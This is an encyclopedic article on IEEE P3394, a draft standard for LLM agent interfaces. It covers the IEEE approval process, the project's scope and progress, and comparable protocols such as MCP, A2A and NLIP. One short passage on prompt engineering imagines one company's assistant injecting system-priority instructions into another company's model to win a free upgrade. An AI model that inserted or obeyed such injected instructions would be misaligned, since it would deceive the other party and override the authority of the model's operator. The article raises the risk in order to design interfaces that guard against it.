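# IEEE P3394: The Draft Standard for Large Language Model Agent Interfaces

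## The 2023 authorization and how an IEEE standard is made

IEEE P3394 is a project to write a standard for how software agents that run on large language models communicate with people, with applications and with one another. A large language model (LLM) is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text. The project belongs to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional body whose standards include the 802.11 family behind Wi-Fi. Within IEEE, it belongs to the Computer Society's Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee. The board of the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), which runs IEEE's standards work, authorized the project on 21 September 2023. In November 2026 the project's web page, IEEE SA's *Standard for Large Language Model Agent Interface*, still gave its status as "Active PAR"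 and listed no published standard from its working group. A PAR, or project authorization request, defines what a proposed standard will cover, and volunteers may start drafting once the board approves it.

### Agents, interfaces and the tools of 2023

An LLM agent is software in which a large language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, often by calling other programs. A program that looks up air fares, picks one and pays for it is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to find a cheap flight hardly counts as one. Definitions differ somewhat. Rosenberg and Jennings (2025), in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, define AI agents as applications that use LLMs to interact with people or other agents in order to perform tasks. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Large Model Based Agents*, define them by their components (interaction, planning,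 action and memory) and include among their examples a personal assistant that draws up travel plans and sets reminders.

Travel also shows why the makers of agents need a common interface. Suppose a traveller asks one company's assistant to book a flight to New York for next Tuesday through an airline's booking agent, which another company built. The two companies have to agree on where the assistant sends the request and in what format, how it proves that it acts for this traveller, and what the reply looks like if the last seat has just been sold. An interface is the agreed form for all of this. Without a common one, each pair of programs needs its own connecting code, so ten assistants and fifty travel services would need five hundred connectors. If they share an interface, each of the sixty programs implements it once. Systems from different makers can then work together without custom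 code between them, which engineers call interoperability.

In 2023 the pressing version of this problem was how to connect a model to tools, and OpenAI introduced two ways to do it within a few months. In March it introduced ChatGPT plugins. To offer one, a company published a short file describing its service in plain language and a machine-readable description of its API (application programming interface, the set of requests a program accepts from other programs). ChatGPT used both to decide when to call the service and what to send.

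In June OpenAI added function calling for developers. The developer sends the model the user's question and a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. If the model selects a function, it returns the function's name and arguments in JSON, a structured text format. The developer's program then runs the function, for example by contacting an airline's server, and sends the result back to the model, which writes the answer.

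Both methods worked, but both used one company's formats. Anthropic and Google adopted others, so a developer who wanted to offer the same tool to several models had to describe it in several formats. The scope of P3394 dates from this period, as its item on authentication and authorization for "LLM plugins" shows. OpenAI retired ChatGPT plugins in the spring of 2024, before the best-known later agent protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), appeared.

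### An earlier attempt: FIPA

Efforts to give agents a common language, including IEEE's, began long before LLMs. In the early 1990s, researchers developed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). Labrou and Finin's *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* describes it as a language of typed messages, usually understood as speech acts. The term comes from philosophy of language, where J. L. Austin and John Searle argued that people often do something by uttering a sentence, such as asking, promising or refusing. Each message in this kind of agent language therefore carries a label for the act the sender performs, separate from the content.

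The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) started in Switzerland in 1996 to write standards for agents built by different developers. In its message language, the sender marks a message as, say, INFORM, REQUEST or PROPOSE. The message can also name an ontology, a formal vocabulary for interpreting its content. In March 2005 FIPA's members voted unanimously to join the IEEE Computer Society, which accepted FIPA on 8 June as its eleventh standards committee.

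Evidence about uptake is patchy. Programmers did implement the specifications, most visibly in JADE, a software framework for building agents. Huget (2012), in *FIPA wants you!*, cited JADE in an appeal to a mailing list of agent researchers. But the appeal also suggests that the move to IEEE had produced little, since seven years later FIPA was still proposing to turn its specifications into IEEE standards. Huget, who is listed as chair on FIPA's home page, called this a significant effort and asked for more members to do the writing and reviewing. That page now describes FIPA as "currently not active".

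*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) gives a technical explanation for why the work stalled. It says that the formal languages FIPA used for content imposed a heavy overhead, and that the ontology field was only a label, so two agents without a shared vocabulary had no procedure for arriving at one. This explanation seems right but incomplete. Fleming and colleagues advocate a rival design, and Huget's appeal is at least as clear evidence of a shortage of volunteers as any evidence of poor engineering.

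LLMs do change the technical side of the problem, because a model can interpret ordinary language and ask when a request is unclear. Fleming and colleagues tested this on 330 flight-booking requests. On the ambiguous ones, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got none right when it could not ask questions and 67% right when it could ask them in its own words. With a formal procedure that checked each required field and asked about the gaps, it got 72% right and used about a third as many model calls. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from asking at all, while the formal procedure mainly reduced the number of calls. The simulated customer always gave the correct answer, which inflates both scores. Still, the result gives some support to P3394's premise that natural language can serve as part of an interface between agents, which FIPA's designers could not assume.

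### From request to published standard

Anyone who wants to start an IEEE standard first submits a project authorization request (PAR). The IEEE Standards Association's *PAR Submitter Overview and Process* (2024) calls for the standard's scope, purpose and need, and for a standards committee to oversee the work. The New Standards Committee (NesCom) checks that the subject falls within IEEE's field, that the right IEEE society is in charge of it and that interested parties are properly represented. NesCom then makes a recommendation to the Standards Board, which decides.

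The authorization process does not include a technical review, and the board need not discuss each project individually. The board approved P3394 on its consent agenda, a list of items that, under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, it approves together unless a member asks to remove one. The September 2023 consent agenda included nearly fifty new projects, according to the meeting's minutes (IEEE SA, 2023). Eight came from the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee, and the others included a guide to choosing cables for nuclear facilities and a security standard for drone light shows. The authorization shows that IEEE found the subject suitable for a project, but it is not evidence of the design's quality, because nobody had yet submitted a design.

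A working group then writes the draft under the supervision of the standards committee. The group's meetings must be open to all interested parties, and participants must disclose their employers and other affiliations. The main rules set no deadline for a first draft other than the expiration of the PAR.

When the committee considers the draft ready, it goes to a ballot. The voters are a separate balloting group, which anyone with an interest may join by paying the relevant fees, and no single category of interest (producers, users and so on) may make up more than a third of it. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* gives the thresholds:

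| Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Invitation to join the balloting group | open at least 15 days |
| First ballot | open at least 30 days |
| Return of ballots | at least 75% of the group |
| Abstentions | less than 30% of the ballots returned |
| Approval | at least 75% of those voting for, or against with comments |

In a balloting group of 40, at least 30 members must return a ballot. If 32 do so and 4 of them abstain, 28 votes remain, and the draft needs 21 approvals. A vote against the draft counts toward the approval calculation only if it includes a comment, so objectors must state their objection to affect the result.

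Much of the work is in resolving comments. A comment resolution group, drawn from the working group, must consider every comment, record whether it accepts, revises or rejects the proposed change, and give reasons unless it accepts the wording as offered. It must then send any substantive change and any unresolved objection back to the voters in a recirculation ballot of at least 10 days, in which they may change their votes. Once a draft has 75% approval, new comments may address only the parts that have changed, the parts those changes affect, or matters still under objection, which prevents each round from reopening the whole argument. A 60-day public review begins with the first ballot, when people outside the balloting group may buy the draft and comment on it but not vote.

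The finished draft goes to the Standards Review Committee (RevCom), which checks whether the ballot followed the rules and whether objectors got a proper answer. RevCom then makes a recommendation to the board, where approval requires at least 75% of the voting members present under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*. At the meeting that authorized P3394, the board rejected a draft on remote sensing from drones that RevCom had recommended, with 3 votes in favour, 11 against and 6 abstentions. The members sent it back for editorial review and another recirculation, partly because of its use of "should" and "shall", which mark advice and obligation respectively in a standard.

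After approval, IEEE edits and publishes the text and drops the "P", which marks a project, from the number. The minutes of September 2023 contain both forms: 1003.1-2017 is a published edition of POSIX, the common interface for Unix-like operating systems, and P1003.1 is the project to write its next edition. A published version of P3394 would likewise appear as IEEE 3394 followed by a year. In a bibliography or a table of standards, "IEEE P3394, 2023" can be mistaken for a published standard, but 2023 is the year IEEE gave permission to begin the project.

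### When the authorization runs out

A PAR lasts four years, and the board sets the expiry at the end of the calendar year. The board approved P3394's in September 2023, and the minutes give its term as "until December 2027". The exact day is presumably 31 December, since the extensions granted at the same meeting all run to that date.

The practical deadline comes earlier, because a committee has to submit its documents at least 50 days before the last board meeting of the year. If that meeting falls in early December, as the board planned for 2023, the P3394 draft would have to reach RevCom by about the middle of October 2027. In its tips for reviewing PARs, IEEE SA (2024) also looks for at least six months between the planned dates of the ballot and of submission to RevCom, so the ballot would open around April 2027. In theory the process could be faster, since the minimum periods for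 the invitation, the public review and one recirculation add up to 85 days, but that would leave almost no time to answer comments.

The committee can also ask for more time. Extensions usually run for one or two years, and NesCom's members consider how much of the work the group has completed. In September 2023 the board granted more than forty extensions, including one for the amendment behind Wi-Fi 7 and one for P2840, a responsible AI licensing project from the same committee that oversees P3394. The same day, it approved the withdrawal of more than thirty projects, including ten on blockchain-based surveillance of pandemics. If the committee neither finishes nor asks for an extension by the deadline, the project becomes subject to administrative withdrawal.

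## The scope of P3394 and the working group's drafting record

Whether the working group can finish before its authorization expires depends on how much the standard has to cover and how much the group has already written. IEEE SA's public scope statement is four sentences long. The first three describe "natural language interfaces" between LLM applications, agents and human users, along with protocols and guidelines for applications that communicate with LLM agents. The fourth lists subjects, "including but not limited to" the seven in the table below. IEEE SA does not explain these subjects, so the table's other columns are an interpretation, with invented examples based on the flight-booking case.

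| Item in the scope | What a standard would have to fix | Example | What the scope leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| API syntax and semantics | Names and types of the fields in a request, and what each one does | `departure_date` takes a calendar date and means the local date at the departure airport | Whether "API" means the model's or the agent's |
| Voice and text format | Encodings for sound and text, language labels, use of transcripts | A spoken request arrives as audio, labelled as English, with a transcript | Whether images and files also count |
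| Conversational flow | Who may send next, how a reply refers to an earlier message, how an exchange ends | The booking agent asks "Morning or evening?" and marks the message as awaiting an answer | "Flow": turn-taking, or the order of steps in a task |
| Prompt engineering integration | Who may instruct the receiving model, and with what priority | The assistant sends "prefers an aisle seat" as a preference, not as an order | "Integration" |
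| LLM chain of thoughts integration | Whether a model's reasoning passes through the interface, and in what form | The booking agent returns two lines on why it chose the 9:15 flight | "Chain of thoughts" and "integration" |
| API endpoint configuration | The address for requests, the version and the means of transport | The assistant sends bookings to version 2 of the airline's address | Who sets the configuration |
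| Authentication and authorization for LLM plugins | How a program proves its identity, and what it may do for whom | A credential lets the assistant book for this traveller but not cancel | "Plugin" |

"Natural language interface" is also undefined. It could mean that agents exchange plain sentences, or that they exchange structured messages containing some plain sentences. The other items suggest the second meaning, since free text alone has no endpoints or field names to standardize.

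### Where the difficulties lie

Syntax is the easier half of the first item. To cap the length of an answer, a developer sets `max_tokens` in Anthropic's API, according to the company's developer documentation page *Thinking*, and `max_output_tokens` in OpenAI's. Both limits count the model's hidden reasoning as well as the visible text, so a program can translate one name into the other. Both companies also have a setting called effort, but OpenAI's guides how much the model reasons, while Anthropic's governs how much work goes into the whole response, including reasoning. A program that copies the value "low" from one API to the other will get no error message, but the result may differ from what its developer intended.

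Even models from the same company differ. Claude Sonnet 5 accepts a request to turn reasoning off, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects the same request with an error. Jakarta EE's *Jakarta Agentic AI*, a draft specification for building agents in Java, leaves LLM APIs unstandardized because they vary too much and change too fast. That is a serious objection to P3394 if "API" means the interface to the model, but a much weaker one if it means the interface to the agent, because the airline can then offer "find a flight" in a standard form and handle its model's requirements internally. The scope permits both readings, though its second sentence, on applications communicating with LLM agents, favours the agent interface.

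Formats for text and voice look easier to standardize. Ecma International's *ECMA-430* (2025) specifies the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), whose messages already have fields for format and subformat.

To standardize conversational flow, the group would first have to define a turn. In Anthropic's API, one assistant turn can include several tool calls and their results, and it ends only when the model has completed its full response. The traveller therefore sees a single reply even when the developer's program has made several requests. The group would also have to decide who stores the conversation history. OpenAI lets a developer either refer to the previous response by its identifier, in which case OpenAI stores the history, or resend the whole history with each request. Between two companies, this choice affects privacy as well as convenience, because under the first arrangement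 the airline holds a record of everything the assistant has asked.

Prompt engineering is the practice of wording instructions so that a model does what the developer wants. It's an odd subject for an interface standard, because wording that works for one model may not work for another. The AI Alliance, a consortium of companies and research institutions, warns that models give instructions from the "system" very high priority, and that developers should therefore control carefully how such instructions reach an agent. If the traveller's assistant could insert one into the airline's model, it could perhaps get a free upgrade. A standard could usefully fix the status of each instruction by requiring messages to carry a label for their sender and priority. But no message format can guarantee that the model will follow the label, because that depends on its training.

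IEEE SA's wording runs the last two items together, so "for LLM plugins" may apply to endpoint configuration as well. In OpenAI's examples, a request goes to a path ending in `/v1/responses`, where "v1" is the version, and carries a secret key. The key identifies the developer's account but not the traveller, and it does not show that the traveller agreed to the purchase. OAuth, the protocol behind "sign in with" buttons, addresses part of this by letting a user grant a program limited permission. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (2025) compares existing methods. It credits OAuth with standardized delegation but classes it as "not agent-native", and lists external security as a limitation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). So P3394 had something to add here, and probably still does.

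How much it could add depends on what "plugin" means. The word could mean only a product that OpenAI has retired, or it could mean any tool or service an agent can call. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) treats MCP as the standard for calling such tools and services. The list also omits how agents find each other, and in March 2026 IEEE authorized a separate project on agent descriptions and registries.

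### Passing a model's reasoning through an interface

A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. In 2023 the phrase mostly referred to a way of prompting in which a developer asked the model to reason step by step, and the steps appeared in the answer. "Integration" might then have meant little more than a labelled place for those steps. Since late 2024, AI companies have released models trained to reason at length before they answer, and the companies' APIs handle that reasoning separately from the response.

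Reasoning might need to cross an interface for several purposes. If the airline's agent chooses a flight with a nine-hour layover, the traveller's assistant might read the agent's reasoning to look for a mistake. It might instead ask for a change without making the agent start again, in which case the reasoning only has to be kept until the next request, and the assistant doesn't need to be able to read it. Or it might set how much reasoning the agent does, since more reasoning takes more time and costs more money.

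Current practice rules out most of the first use. Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought. A second model summarizes it, and on recent models developers receive the summary only if they request it. Anthropic says it does this to prevent misuse. If a developer asks the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer, the API may refuse with the label `reasoning_extraction`. OpenAI also hides the reasoning text, but it reports the number of reasoning tokens (the units of text by which it bills).

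Anthropic changed how its models return reasoning while P3394 was in progress. It released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and the first Claude 4 models in May. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models returned summaries. If the working group had defined a field for full reasoning in February, that field would have been empty for Anthropic's newest models by the end of May.

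The second use is possible within limits. Both companies return the reasoning in encrypted form, and the developer's program passes it back unchanged with the next request. Anthropic's server decrypts it and restores the original for the model. OpenAI's models can reuse such reasoning only within a family, so the three GPT-5.6 models can use one another's, but GPT-5.5 cannot use theirs. An assistant built on Claude could therefore store an encrypted item from an airline agent built on GPT and return it later, but could not read it or continue from it.

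Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an exception. A contributor to the OpenAI developer forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* points out that OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, gives full access to its reasoning. OpenAI's Java library accommodates all these cases. Its documentation for *Class ResponseReasoningItem* lists separate fields for a summary, reasoning text and encrypted content, the last two optional.

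A similar design would probably suit P3394. The reasoning would be an optional item, labelled as full text, summary or encrypted, and recipients would have to be able to work without it. A mandatory field for raw reasoning would exclude the models that Anthropic and OpenAI now offer through their APIs. The group could also leave out the chain of thought and require the agent to explain its decision in the ordinary reply ("this was the only fare under your limit"). Any provider could support that, and it may be enough for a traveller. It would be weaker evidence for an audit, because the model writes the explanation for the reader and may omit what led to the choice. IEEE SA's scope does not specify which of these the working group intends.

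### The working group and its chair

The group is called LLM-AAI, for Large Language Model Application and Agent Interface. Its chair, Richard Tong, also chairs the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee*. He therefore leads both the volunteers who write the draft and the committee that decides when it is ready for a ballot. The balloting group and the board's review later provide a more independent check.

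Tong's background is in educational software. According to the biography in *Shaping the Future of AI Standardization*, IEEE's page for a keynote Tong gave, Tong was formerly chief architect of Squirrel Ai Learning, which sells adaptive tutoring, and formerly chaired IEEE's Learning Technology Standards Committee. The biography also lists Tong as a co-founder of NEOLAF, "the agent company for education", and the main researcher behind the agent framework of the same name.

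NEOLAF stands for "never ending open learning adaptive framework". Tong and Hu (2024), in *Future of Education with Neuro-Symbolic AI Agents in Self-Improving Adaptive Instructional Systems*, present it as a neuro-symbolic agent, which combines a neural network such as an LLM with explicit symbols and rules. They report a proof-of-concept test on solving mathematics problems. Nothing public connects the framework's design to P3394. Still, someone who has spent years connecting tutoring programs to school systems knows the interoperability problem firsthand, and the co-founder of an agent company also has a commercial interest in how the standard turns out. IEEE's disclosure rules cover such affiliations but do not bar anyone from taking part.

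IEEE SA also designates P3394 an open-source project, with the BSD 3-Clause licence for contributions. This licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code, provided they keep the copyright notice and disclaimer and do not use the contributors' names as an endorsement. Such permissive terms suit an interface that competing companies are supposed to adopt, because a company can copy the code into its product without publishing the rest of the product's code. IEEE's *Interoperability Standards for Adaptive Instructional Systems (AISs)* instead uses Apache 2.0, which adds an explicit patent licence. The open-source designation does not mean that any code exists or that the text of the standard is free to read.

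### What the group has reported, 2024 to 2026

The earliest substantial description comes from the chair. In March 2024 Tong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Deploying Industry Standards for Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED)*, wrote that P3394 "outlines protocols and interfaces" for LLM agents and aims at interoperability, security and efficiency when they deal with people, other agents and traditional systems. They placed it among standards for emerging technologies that schools and software makers could build on, next to P3428, a newer project on educational agents. The description hardly goes beyond the scope and contains no message format, architecture or example, although its present tense could suggest a finished document. The paper gives more detail on method, recommending that standards groups start from requirements and use cases, draft an initial specification,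 and then revise it based on pilot implementations.

Some readers mistook the project for a finished standard. In September 2024, Wang and colleagues introduced P3394 as one of two "existing standards" on agents and gave its publication date as 21 September 2023, the day the project was authorized.

The only account of the drafting comes from a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list. On 5 March 2025 Samuele Marro, a doctoral student at Oxford, invited the list's members to join a new group on communication between LLM agents. Julian Padget (2025) of the University of Bath replied the next day, in *WG - Agent-to-Agent LLM Communication Standardization*, that IEEE already had a group on the subject, which had "been going for about a year now" and was developing a reference implementation to publish under the BSD licence. A reference implementation is working code that shows how a specification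 is meant to behave. Other developers can test their programs against it, and writing it tends to expose gaps in the specification that a committee overlooks.

Padget said he had not managed to attend a meeting for a while and was relying on the group's emails. His account is second-hand, but he had no evident reason to promote the project, and the licence he described matches the one IEEE SA lists. He added that the focus was on the API and that the specification would need to accommodate various communication protocols. This last point seems to be his own view of what the design required.

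In a reply the same day, Marro (2025) mentioned having taken part in P3394's founding meeting and still attending occasionally, and described the group's focus as "more on broad-scope standards". Marro's own group was to be "lean" and practical, starting with narrow questions such as how agents choose a message format and describe their services. It was running by 17 March and, according to the invitation, the creators of all the major agent protocols had joined. So at least one early participant in P3394 thought there was room for a second, faster effort on part of the same problem.

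Two months later Tong gave a keynote at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The abstract, which IEEE posted on 5 May, calls P3394 one of the committee's "foundational efforts" but does not mention a draft, a code release or a ballot date. Tong's biography refers to the "IEEE 3394" working group, but the missing "P" looks like a slip, since IEEE SA still listed the standard as a project eighteen months later.

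In November 2026, IEEE SA's page gave P3394's status as "Active PAR". The line "No Active Projects" appears under the group's other activities and means that LLM-AAI has no project besides P3394. The page links to no draft or code, and web searches at the end of 2026 found no public draft, code repository, minutes or ballot notice. These could exist without appearing in the searches, since IEEE working groups often share drafts only with their members, a repository may be private or have an unexpected name, and ballot invitations go to people who have registered their interest.

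By then the project had been open for just over three years. The same committee moved faster on its standard for systems that make LLMs run more efficiently, which went from authorization in December 2024 to approval in June 2026, a little under eighteen months (IEEE, 2026). The comparison is loose, because that standard concerns how a company builds and measures its own system, whereas P3394 needs competing companies to agree on what their systems exchange. The "Active PAR" label also does not indicate how far the group has got, since it applies whether the draft is a few pages of notes or a complete text about to be voted on.

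## Agent protocols from industry and other standards bodies, 2024 to 2026

While the P3394 group was drafting its standard, Anthropic and Google released the two agent protocols that companies now use most, and Ecma International took a third from first draft to published standard in about seven months. All three can handle the flight booking used as an example so far, though they divide the work differently.

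### MCP: calling a tool

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It connects AI applications to outside tools and data, as plugins and function calling did in 2023, but in a format any company may use. For example, an airline can write one MCP server, a program that lets any assistant that supports MCP call the airline's tools.

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a flight from Chicago to New York on Tuesday 12 January 2027. The assistant fetches the airline's list of tools, and its model picks one. The assistant then sends a message like this, simplified from the example on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog:

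```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_flights",
    "arguments": {
      "from": "ORD",
      "to": "JFK",
      "departure_date": "2027-01-12"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer part follows JSON-RPC, an older format for asking another computer to run a function, and `tools/call` is the same for every tool. MCP standardizes how to call a tool but doesn't define a flight search, so each airline chooses its tool's name and arguments. A second airline could name its tool `find_fares` and ask for `date`, and the assistant's model would have to work out from the descriptions that the two tools do the same thing.

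Booking takes another call. If the airline needs a confirmation first, its server replies with `input_required` and a question, such as whether the traveller accepts a fare of $214. The assistant gets the answer and resends the booking call with it attached.

### A2A: handing a task to another agent

Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 for cases where the other side is an agent too. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque: the caller does not see its tools, memory, model or plan. What the caller does see is an agent card, a file at a fixed address on the airline's website. A shortened one might look like this:

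```json
{
  "name": "Example Air booking agent",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0",
      "url": "https://agents.example.com/booking"
    }
  ],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "book-flight",
      "description": "Finds and books seats on our flights"
    }
  ]
}
```

A full card also covers authentication and the formats the agent accepts. The assistant takes the first interface it supports and sends a request, which can be in plain English, such as "one seat to New York on 12 January, on the aisle if possible, for under $250". The airline's agent opens a task with its own identifier and reports the task's state as it works. If two flights fit, the state changes to "input required" and the assistant answers under the same identifier. If the traveller has to sign in before paying, the state changes to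 "authorization required". When the task reaches "completed", the agent delivers what A2A calls an artifact, in this case the ticket.

A task can also end as failed, canceled or rejected. Any message sent to a task after it ends produces an error, so changing the seat the next day requires a new task. For a long wait, such as a place on a standby list, the assistant can register a web address where the airline's agent will report changes.

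A single booking can use both protocols. The airline's agent may use MCP to call the airline's reservation system, and the traveller's assistant does not need any information about that call.

### NLIP: plain language in a standard envelope

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) is the closest comparison with P3394 because it also went through a formal standards body. It began in the Enterprise Neurosystem Group, an open-source consortium. Ecma International's *TC56 on Natural Language Interaction Protocol for communication with AI agents* (2025) dates the start to March 2024, while *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2026) dates it to June. Ecma formed technical committee TC56 for the work in December 2024.

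TC56 approved a first draft of the NLIP specification on 1 May 2025 and put it on GitHub for public comment. A second draft followed on 16 July, along with a first draft on carrying NLIP over WebSocket, a two-way internet connection. Ecma International planned a third draft for 1 September and approval in December (*Call for participation and comments on revised NLIP specification*, 2025). It approved the standard in December and published it as ECMA-430.

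That is a year from committee to standard, whereas P3394 had no public draft more than three years after its authorization. The comparison flatters NLIP somewhat. Its developers had defined a first version by October 2024, before TC56 existed, and they kept meeting weekly to build prototypes while the Ecma team met monthly on the text. The core of NLIP is also very small. A message has three required fields and two optional ones, and the flight request could look like this:

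```json
{
  "format": "text",
  "subformat": "english",
  "content": "Please book one aisle seat to New York on 12 January, under $250.",
  "submessages": [
    {
      "format": "location",
      "subformat": "text",
      "label": "departure",
      "content": "O'Hare International Airport, Chicago"
    }
  ]
}
```

`format` gives the kind of content, `subformat` narrows it further, such as to a language or an audio encoding, and `content` holds the request. The message type, the other optional field, is a hint whose meaning the two sides agree on between themselves. The airline's model turns the sentence into the fields its reservation system needs, so the airline can rename those fields without breaking anyone else's software.

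However, the model may misread the sentence. "Next Tuesday", said on a Sunday, could mean in two days or in nine. Xing and colleagues call this kind of problem semantic drift, and they recommend attaching structured submessages and checking the result against local rules. An airline that follows this advice again has to agree on some fields.

NLIP's developers have also compared its speed with A2A's. In a customer-support test with three agents, NLIP's coordination messages took about a ninth as long as A2A's on two laptops and a quarter as long on another. Most of the difference came from the time A2A's software took to open connections. When both protocols could reuse connections, NLIP's advantage fell to a factor of 2.75 on one machine and 1.27 on a faster one. The measurements exclude the time the models take to produce their answers, which would probably be much longer in a real booking,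 so speed is a weak reason to choose either protocol.

There is less evidence of use for NLIP than for the other two. AG2, a framework for building agents, added NLIP support in April 2026. AG2 reported more than a million downloads the month before, but that figure doesn't show how many developers use NLIP.

### Who governs the protocols now

On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation. This is a directed fund under the Linux Foundation, co-founded by Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anthropic transferred the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the new foundation. By then developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported the protocol.

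The transfer changed who legally holds MCP more than how it is run day to day. Anthropic wrote that the governance model would "remain unchanged", with the project's maintainers in charge. The core maintainers now include Nick Cooper of OpenAI, so Anthropic does not decide alone. But MCP has no rule like IEEE's, which limits the share of voters who can come from any one interest group.

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol into A2A that August. The maintainers froze version 1.0, the first stable version, on 12 March 2026. On 17 August A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both A2A and MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organizations. It also gives examples of actual use, which are better evidence than a list of supporters. Huawei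 uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps. NLIP remains with Ecma's TC56.

### The MCP specification of July 2026

The MCP maintainers released a major revision on 28 July 2026, the fifth version of the specification according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The main change is the removal of sessions. Previously, an assistant had to identify itself before its first call, and the airline's server could issue a session number that the assistant had to include in every later call. If the airline ran several servers, a call failed when it reached one that did not recognize the number, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains. Now each call carries everything the server needs, including the protocol version, so any of the airline's servers can answer it. If the airline needs to keep track of a fare between the search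 and the booking, its search tool returns a quote number, which the model passes to the booking tool.

The revision also tightened authorization. The assistant must check which server issued a permission before using it, and may not reuse one server's credentials with another. Features the maintainers retire will keep working for at least twelve months. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap schedules the next version for 30 March 2027 and further versions every six months after that.

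A2A has changed just as much. Ghumare writes that almost all the field-level details in the 2025 guides to A2A, including his own, are now wrong. If IEEE had published a standard in 2025 that copied either protocol's messages, it would already have needed a revision. P3394's slow progress has at least avoided such a revision, which would have required a new authorization and a new ballot.

### How much of P3394's scope the protocols cover

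No known document connects P3394 to MCP, A2A or NLIP. Xing and colleagues compare NLIP with protocols going back to KQML and FIPA but do not mention P3394. The overlap in the table below is therefore inferred from the wording of IEEE SA's scope statement for P3394.

| Item in P3394's scope | MCP | A2A | NLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| API syntax and semantics | Yes for the call; each server defines its own arguments | Yes for messages, tasks and results | Envelope only |
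| Voice and text format | Partly: labels types of content | Partly: text, files and data; the card lists accepted types | Yes, including language and audio encoding |
| Conversational flow | Partly: a server can ask for missing input | Yes, through task states | Partly: a token links related messages |
| Prompt engineering integration | Partly: servers can offer ready-made prompts | No | No |
| LLM chain of thoughts integration | No | No, by design | No dedicated field |
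| API endpoint configuration | Yes: version in each call, optional discovery | Yes: address, version and transport in the card | Yes: rules for HTTP, WebSocket and AMQP |
| Authentication and authorization | Yes, if the user is present | Yes: methods in the card, a state for missing authorization | Yes: authentication tokens and three security profiles |

The clearest gap in these protocols is the lack of a field for the model's reasoning, which the designers seem to have omitted on purpose. A2A hides an agent's internal plan, and Xing and colleagues list leaks of a model's chain of thought among the threats a protocol should help prevent. Adding a reasoning field to P3394 would require overcoming that objection and AI companies' refusal to release the reasoning text. The other gap is the lack of a label for an instruction's priority.

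Authorization is less complete than the table suggests. The Model Context Protocol roadmap acknowledges that MCP's rules assume a person at a browser who can give consent. If the airline cancels the flight overnight, the assistant may need to rebook while the traveller is asleep, and the airline needs some proof that the assistant is allowed to. MCP's maintainers are setting up a working group on this problem, so P3394 may soon no longer be the only effort to address it.

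### IETF, W3C and Interoperable Context

That working group plans to coordinate with two groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. One maintains OAuth, and the other, WIMSE, deals with the identity of programs. Other IETF work on agents is at an earlier stage. Two drafts from 2026 propose ways to carry agent messages over a low-latency transport, and Rosenberg and Jennings's 2025 framework is also an IETF draft. Anyone may submit such a draft, so a draft does not imply the IETF's approval.

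The W3C has an AI Agent Protocol community group. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) names it as one place where companies, universities and open-source developers could maintain agent specifications together. W3C community groups can publish specifications, but these are not W3C standards.

The newest effort aims to let users move their data between agents. Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and the software company Notion announced a group called Interoperable Context on 7 December 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Team Up to Make AI Data Portable* (2026). In their open letter, Interoperable Context (2026), the companies promise to support common formats for documents, instructions and "skills" (reusable guidance for an agent), building on MCP and other existing standards. They accept that conversation histories and memories may stay private to one company's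 product. A traveller could move a written list of seat and airline preferences to a new assistant, but perhaps not what the old one had learned from past bookings. The letter contains no specification or timetable.

### Do agents need a formal standard?

In *LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2025) argue that agent communication urgently needs a standard and that telecommunications offers the model. They compare the variety of agent protocols to the "protocol wars" of the 1970s to 1990s, when incompatible designs held back computer networking until TCP/IP prevailed. Their proposal, LACP, has three layers. The top layer gives each message one of a few basic types: PLAN for an intention, ACT for a tool call and OBSERVE for a result. The middle layer signs and numbers messages, and is meant to let several steps succeed or fail together.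 The bottom layer delivers the messages.

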